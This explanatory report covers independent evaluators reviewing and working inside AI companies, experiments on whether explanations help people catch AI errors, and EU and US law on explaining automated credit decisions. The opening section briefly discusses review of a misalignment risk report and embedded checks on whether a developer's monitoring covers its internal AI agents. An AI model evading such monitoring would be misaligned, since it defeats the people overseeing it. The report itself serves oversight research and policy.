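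METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of the review. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after comments from the company but kept its conclusions.

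Even this limited access revealed that Anthropic's public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than the company was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published about AI speeding up its research with what METR learned from the private version. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of this because the evidence remains private.

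In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

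| | METR's review of Anthropic's August report | METR inside Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's four assessors, from November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | One internal report | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Can the company redact? | Yes, any part | Yes, certain sensitive findings | Yes, confidential information |

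A company's right to redact is hard to avoid, since publishing some findings would help attackers. Anthropic says that other information, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Readers can better judge a redacted report if the evaluators say how much the company removed and whether the redactions affected their conclusions, as METR did in its review.

Evaluators working inside a company can check claims that no outsider could test. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes a list of claims for them to check, starting with whether a developer's monitoring covers every place where it uses AI agents internally. Checking this requires knowing where the agents are running. Hobbhahn is a founder of Apollo Research, so the post partly describes a service that Apollo wants to provide, but it is specific enough for others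 to use.

The strongest criticism concerns independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's access began, SE Gyges (2026) argues that this kind of standard is too low. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access.

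The October terms partly address this problem, because a company that can't veto a report has less control over the evaluator. But no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. The company compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning, which may be enough if customers, investors or governments act on it.

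## Whether explanations help people oversee AI decisions

Evaluators such as METR examine a handful of systems. For everyday decisions, organisations more often rely on an employee who can overrule the system, such as a loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations. In tests on thousands of people, seeing the system's reasons often did not help them accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, although organisations often assume it does.

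*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong recommendation from the system, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance is 15/20 = 75%, under-reliance is 4/80 = 5%, and the officer makes 81 correct decisions. Suppose explanations then make the officer more suspicious, and the officer accepts only 68 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls to 50%, but the officer makes only 78 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 that would result from accepting everything.

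Experimenters use tasks with known answers and separately count how often people accept the system's wrong answers and how often they reject its correct ones. Overall accuracy can mislead. If the system is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will raise accuracy, even a meaningless explanation.

### Readable models and unnoticed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some people also saw the model's formula. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

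People who saw the formula for the two-fact model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. This was despite the fact that, in the first experiment, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

Seeing the formula also made one kind of error harder to catch. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the overpricing less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second).

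The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The bank could easily adopt both changes. However, the experiments used one simple model and lay participants, so they don't show how well a trained loan officer would do.

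### Clinicians and a biased model

Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and about half also saw image-based explanations.

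| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but much of the harm clearly remained even with explanations.

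The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of these explanations should have alerted clinicians to the bias, because they showed the models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have known how to interpret the highlighted areas, since knowing how to diagnose pneumonia is different from knowing how an image model fails.

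The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 non-experts found counterfactual explanations more understandable and satisfying than LIME's, but this doesn't show that counterfactual explanations would help them catch more errors.

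### When an explanation is cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In five experiments with 731 participants, a simulated AI, usually set to be 80% accurate, suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

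The table shows how much over-reliance fell. The figures are on the scale of the researchers' statistical models, not percentages. An interval that includes zero means there may have been no effect.

| Comparison | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted path or none, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or none, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or none, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
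| Highlighted path or written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighted paths helped people in the hard maze, where tracing a path is much easier than finding one. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to check, and people who received them did no better than people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

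These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The path fully justifies the answer, and anyone can see the flaw in a bad one. Most explanations of AI decisions are less complete and harder to check. If the bank's network reports that a missed payment added 0.45 to an applicant's refusal risk, the officer can't tell whether 0.45 is right or whether the network should have refused the loan. If the network instead highlights the line of the bank statement where it found the missed payment, the officer can check that line in seconds and would catch a misread statement, but not a bad lending policy.

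Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait for an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures like this reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose the software its officers preferred might end up with a worse design.

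### Human and AI teams

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to conduct a *meta-analysis*, finding and combining 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, or 5.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

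The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar gain (0.64) and a similar loss (0.23), so the switch to generative AI has not removed the problem.

The new analysis is more favourable to explanations than the experiments above. People gained more from AI in studies where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is a reason to doubt that explanations are useless, but weak evidence that they improve oversight. The studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The measure also compares people who have AI with people who don't, so explanations could increase the gain just by persuading people to copy a good AI.

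Teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. At the bank, the network could estimate the risk from the financial data, while an officer could phone the applicant about a payment that looks like a mistake and get information the network doesn't have.

An organization can have reasons besides average performance to keep a person involved. For example, a bank might accept a few more ordinary mistakes if its officers reliably caught the rare disastrous ones. These averages don't show whether people reliably catch such mistakes.

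### Can a reviewer stop discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on this with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

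One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each AI's screen also showed a LIME-based grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that the generic AI's grades were plus signs for men and minus signs for women.

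Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Neither had much influence, since people chose an applicant whom the AI graded two steps higher only about 55% of the time. Still, the AIs changed outcomes by gender. People without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the generic AI were biased against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

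The experiment shows that professionals can see a discriminatory weighting, along with a warning, and still let it affect their choices. It doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who had an AI also saw explanations.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that parole decisions became fairer when people saw visual explanations of the AI's ethnic bias as they decided. These explanations describe the AI's general bias rather than the reasons for one recommendation, which may be why they worked better than plus and minus signs for each applicant.

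*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a reviewer looking for discrimination may have no agreed correct outcome to compare a decision with, a problem the maze participants did not have. European discrimination law depends heavily on context and judges' intuition, so a reviewer could comply with a developer's statistical definition of fairness and still miss unlawful treatment.

### Expertise, time and authority

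Even an explanation that is easy to check is little use to someone who doesn't know what a mistake looks like. In follow-up interviews and workshops, some of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study said they needed feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Banks can give loan officers this feedback only on approved loans.

An officer with 60 files to check in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to look at a highlighted payment but probably not to read a year of statements.

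Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system and a reason to do so. Participants in the Joint Research Centre study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and continuous monitoring of the results.

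The authority to overrule an AI system can also do harm. US judges can reject risk scores, and they often do so to detain people whom the scoring tool recommended for release. In some places, judges have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

The evidence on judges comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision.

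Green's more original claim is that oversight policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, partly because judges could overrule them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green calls this contradictory. If the score must not affect the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does affect the sentence, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

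Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they chose to deploy the system.

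He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to use it only after public review and approval.

One reply is that Green generalises too much from badly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The maze experiments support this, and Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design could help but doubts it would be enough.

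*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) replies that oversight should not depend on one person. It proposes that some people check individual outputs, others watch for problems across many cases, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. This proposal is partly compatible with Green's view, because he criticizes only the use of people to judge individual outputs, and his alternative also relies on institutions.

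Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, but he is right to demand evidence. The bank could test its officers by adding 200 recommendations that it knows are wrong to their normal work, and cancelling any that they approve. If the officers catch 30 of them, or 15%, and the network is wrong in 5% of cases, then 4.25% of decisions will still be wrong after review, even if the officers never reject a right answer. A bank with that result should not present its officers as a safeguard.

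### One decision or many

An auditor looking for patterns across many decisions can detect unequal treatment that a caseworker judging one decision at a time might miss. Suppose the network refuses 10% of applicants from one group and 15% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. A caseworker who handles 40 files from each group would expect to see about four refusals in the first and six in the second. That difference could easily be chance, and every refusal might have a sensible reason. An auditor with 10,000 files from each group would see about 1,000 refusals in the first and 1,500 in the second, and could be almost certain that the network treats the groups differently.

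Explanations that fail caseworkers may therefore still help auditors, who have weeks instead of minutes and can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test on thousands of cases. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made participants worse at catching its error, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the same formula to find that error. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms after noticing how much the formula added for each one.

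That is only one example, and the formula was simple and exact. None of these experiments asked people to search thousands of decisions for a pattern, with and without explanations. Researchers could do this by planting several kinds of discrimination in a lending model, giving two groups of auditors the same files and the same amount of time, and giving only one group the explanations. They could then compare how many planted problems each group found and how many false alarms it raised to see whether the explanations helped.

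## What laws require and whether systems can supply it

A refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not experiments show that explanations help people. In the European Union, that right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and from two court judgments about credit scores.

### The European right to an explanation

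Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, the person must be able to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

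Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. Companies could also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and decided nothing, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

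The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second problem in its December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. An agency whose scores effectively determine the outcome therefore can't leave the explanation to the lender.

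The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the first problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

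The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a way she could understand, which of her data it had used, however complex the calculation was. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result it had sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

"Actually applied" amounts to a legal requirement for a faithful explanation. An explanation that describes equal weights may sound reasonable, but it is no use to CK if a different calculation lost her the contract.

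### Why a formula is not enough

The court also held that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

Even a short formula can leave out what an applicant needs. The single unit in the first section calculated 0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 × debt ratio − 0.2 × years in the job, which gave the applicant a score of 1.05. An applicant given only the formula would not know that the bank refuses anyone who scores above 1. It would help more to hear that the bank would have approved the loan with no missed payment (0.25), with one more year in the job (0.85), or with debts at 26% of income instead of 30% (0.99).

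The court suggested that this kind of explanation, a counterfactual, could be enough for a credit profile. A company can produce one for almost any model, but Bordt and colleagues found that the company may have more than a hundred to choose from.

CK also had no way to check what she was told. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have seen whether the rule gave consistent results. But the list would have contained other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

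The court ruled that a company with such an objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person can see. It also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

This seems a good compromise, because an authority with the formula and the list can test whether an explanation is faithful. Few applicants could do that even with full access. It works only if the authority has the expertise, which the Vienna court had to hire.

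These rules could change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those amendments were still under negotiation when separate changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank buys its network, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

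| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires | Start date for credit scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Documents showing that the system complies | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | A system that logs events automatically. Each party keeps the logs it controls, generally for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
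| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and how to interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | A system that people can oversee, and overseers with competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Individual explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but see below |

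The first four duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

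Other parts of the Act already apply. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most rules on telling people about AI and AI-generated content in August 2026. On 2 December 2026, a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect, and so did a duty to mark synthetic content from older systems.

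It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until then.

The Omnibus also contains an exemption that may matter more. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers can keep selling an unchanged model after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86, so a bank that kept an old scoring model might never have to give an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

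Even where it applies, Article 86 adds less than it seems to, because the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* gives the right to an explanation only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Anyone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR therefore has to use the GDPR instead. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 remains secondary to the GDPR for this reason. Article 86 is probably most useful for decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, which the GDPR covers only if the system's output effectively settles them. If a loan officer weighs the network's score against a phone call with the applicant, Article 86 could oblige the bank to say how much the score counted.

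Two of the other duties are also weaker than the table suggests. In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* requires instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A supplier whose network has no such ability could claim that there is nothing to describe, although the same article requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs. *Article 26* of the same text requires a deployer to keep logs only if they are under its control. It must keep them for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law requires. But a deployer that deleted its logs after six months could not reconstruct a refusal that someone challenged after nine.

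### Specific reasons under United States credit law

For decades, United States law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has to give the applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

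The regulation contains no exception for complicated models. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in a circular that they could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the regulation itself still requires lenders to give reasons.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and reporting the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. It can also use another method that gives similar results. The commentary advises against listing more than four reasons.

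The choice of comparison can change the order of the reasons. On the bank's scorecard, the applicant got 0 of 2 points for payment record, 2 of 2 for debts and 0 of 1 for time in the job. The pass mark was 3. People can score exactly 3 with enough time in the job and either a clean payment record or low debts. If half of the people who scored 3 did so each way, they averaged 1 point on each factor. The applicant is 1 point below that average on both payment record and time in the job, so the two reasons tie.

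Now suppose 80% of all applicants have a clean record and 50% have been in their job long enough. The averages are then 1.6 and 0.5, so the missed payment becomes the main reason by a wide margin. Both letters would be acceptable, and both would correctly leave out the applicant's debts.

The American duty is narrower than the European one. A lender has to name the factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to explain how they affected the result or what would have changed it. The American duty is also easier to enforce, because the lender must give reasons for every refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them, and a regulator can compare thousands of letters with the lender's files.

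### Canada and Colorado

Canada's rules for banks are meant to serve the supervisor instead of the applicant. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and review and monitor the riskier ones more closely. The guideline covers AI models and models bought from suppliers.

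This approach can catch problems that no applicant would notice, such as a model that has become less accurate since the economy changed. But it gives rejected applicants no written explanation and no right to complain.

Colorado tried to combine the two approaches. Its AI law, enacted in May 2024, was the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. Developers would have to document their systems for the organisations that use them, and those organisations would have to assess the risk of discrimination. After an unfavourable decision, the organisations would also have to tell people the reasons, how far AI contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. People would be able to correct wrong data and appeal.

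In 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite of the law and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The president criticised it in an order that December, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block its enforcement. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what a state might demand than of settled law that lenders can rely on.

### What each kind of system could prove

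The table takes one or two duties from each regime and lists the evidence that the bank could offer with each kind of system.

| Duty | Scorecard | Neural network | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR: explain the procedure actually applied | The card and the applicant's points | Reruns showing which changes reverse the refusal | The rules that fired, and the statement lines behind each fact |
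| AI Act: log events automatically | Inputs, card version and score | Inputs, exact model version, settings and score | The same, plus every fact the network extracted |
| Regulation B: give the principal reasons | Points lost on each factor | Scores for each input from a fixed method, checked by reruns | The rule that caused the refusal |
| Guideline E-23: review and monitor the model | Recomputed scores and repayment records | Tests on past loans, repeated as conditions change | Separate tests of the extraction and the rules |
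| Colorado's 2024 text: let people correct data and appeal | A new total with the corrected fact | A rerun on the same version | A corrected fact and a second run of the rules |

All three systems could probably meet every duty in the table, so none of these laws effectively bans neural networks. But the systems' evidence differs a good deal in cost and quality, and the scorecard's is the easiest to check.

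The network does best on the GDPR duty, because a rerun shows exactly what that version would have done with different facts. It does worse on Regulation B, because the bank has to rank the inputs, and the ranking can reverse when the reference population changes, as the Shapley example showed. The bank can list both inputs in the letter when there are only two, but with 50 inputs and room for four reasons, a change of method could remove a reason from the letter. The bank should therefore fix its method in advance and check each stated reason by changing that fact and rerunning the application. A fact can still matter in combination with others even if changing it alone makes no difference.

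The neural network in a hybrid system can extract the wrong facts, so a bank that wants to satisfy a court should keep the page of the bank statement where the network found a missed payment.

To check any of the three for discrimination, the bank has to compare groups using data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The Omnibus made this easier in July 2026 by letting providers and deployers of any AI system process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. But the provision does not require anyone to look for bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

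### When the bank buys its model

Many banks don't build their own scoring models. If the bank buys its network from a software company and runs it in-house, the applicant's claim is against the bank. The bank has the application, the score and the refusal letter, but the software company has the training data, the test results and the knowledge of how the network works.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't solve this problem because it applies to companies that calculate a person's score and pass it on. This supplier sold a program and has probably never handled the applicant's data.

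The AI Act will help somewhat from December 2027, because the supplier will have to give the bank usable instructions. But each side may assume the other is keeping the evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant who prepares companies for the Act, describes deployers who treat compliance as "the vendor's job" and can't show how they themselves used, monitored or logged a system.

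A bank that changes the model has a stronger claim to evidence. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that when a company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by modifying or integrating it, the original provider must cooperate closely. The original provider has to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. The Omnibus also added fines for companies that break this rule. A bank that becomes the new provider would take on all of a provider's duties, so few banks will modify a model just to get the documents. A bank that uses the model as sold has to get the same access through its contract.

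The most useful thing to ask for is probably permission to run altered applications through the exact version that made each decision. That is enough to produce and check counterfactuals, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal any weights. But testing every refusal could be expensive. If the bank refuses 15,000 people a year and tries five values for each of ten facts, it needs 750,000 runs. At 10 cents a run, that would cost €75,000 a year, and the bank might test only the refusals that people complain about.

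US lenders can't avoid explaining a decision by blaming the model's supplier, because "your score was too low" isn't an acceptable reason. They therefore have a strong incentive to buy only models whose scores come with usable reasons. European law would have a similar effect if courts refused to accept a supplier's secrecy as an excuse, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests they should.

### Should the law favour readable models?

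None of these laws requires a bank to use a scorecard. The Omnibus lists the technologies that official assessors can apply to examine, with separate codes for symbolic systems and machine learning, so the AI Act is clearly meant to cover both.

Rudin, whose two proposals appeared earlier, wants the law to favour readable models in high-stakes decisions. The case law gives her some support. If a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, however complex, it can do so with much less effort, and with much less doubt that the explanation is true, when its model is readable.

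The AI Act may also create an unintended incentive to use simpler models. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A bank's scorecard could therefore fall outside the Act if staff set the points, but might be covered if a computer learned them from past loans. The bank would avoid the duties on documentation, logging and oversight by choosing the simpler model, but DUO and Robodebt show that simple rules can do serious harm without those safeguards.

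The main argument against favouring readable models is that legal requirements should focus on results. A bank serves applicants better with a neural network that makes fewer mistakes and discriminates less than with a poor scorecard whose decisions it can explain clearly in a letter. A general preference for readable models would also make little sense for systems that process documents or images, where no good readable model may exist.

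Rudin's weaker rule seems justified for lending decisions based on tabular data. It would require a bank that uses an opaque model to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Banks would not be locked into today's methods, but they would have to justify opacity because they benefit from it.

### Disclosure without power

All these duties assume that information helps people protect themselves. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged this in *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016. They argue that transparency achieves little, and may only make people cynical, if nobody can use what it reveals to make the powerful change their behaviour. It can also burden individuals with finding, understanding and acting on the information. Organisations can even hide things by disclosing so much that nobody finds what matters.

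CK's case supports them. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her enough information, and that ruling became final. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce it but decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more. More than five years after the ruling, the Court of Justice was still explaining what the company had to tell her. Few people would fight for that long over being refused a €10 phone contract, and a company that knows this has little reason to explain itself properly the first time.

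New York City's hiring law, described earlier, had much the same weakness, since it required disclosure but the city did little to enforce it.

One reply is that disclosure can give people power. People who know the reason for a decision can find others in the same position, and a lawyer or journalist can build a case from the pattern. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule might have ended the scheme years earlier. Ananny and Crawford could accept this, because disclosure has this effect only when lawyers, journalists and courts are able to act.

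A second reply is to give people the power to act on the explanation. The Court of Justice did this in principle when it held that the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for the same approach to Article 86. People would first ask for an explanation and could then take it to the national authority if it pointed to a breach. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain one.

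The proposal to explain decisions without being asked is the most valuable of these, because it doesn't depend on applicants knowing their rights. American lenders already do something similar. BEUC is less convincing when it suggests that an explanation should let consumers recognise failures such as biased training data or poor validation. A letter about one loan can't reveal such failures, and adding enough detail to attempt it would probably make the letter too long to meet the court's requirement that it be concise.

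People also need an authority to complain to. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint these authorities, but when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the Omnibus was published, only five had notified the Commission of a confirmed contact point for AI supervision. Three more were awaiting final national decisions.

Consumer organisations may fill part of the gap. Since July 2026, they have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, so one organisation could gather thousands of applicants' refusal letters and ask a court to order the bank to disclose its records. But it could not sue over most of the records described here until the high-risk duties apply.
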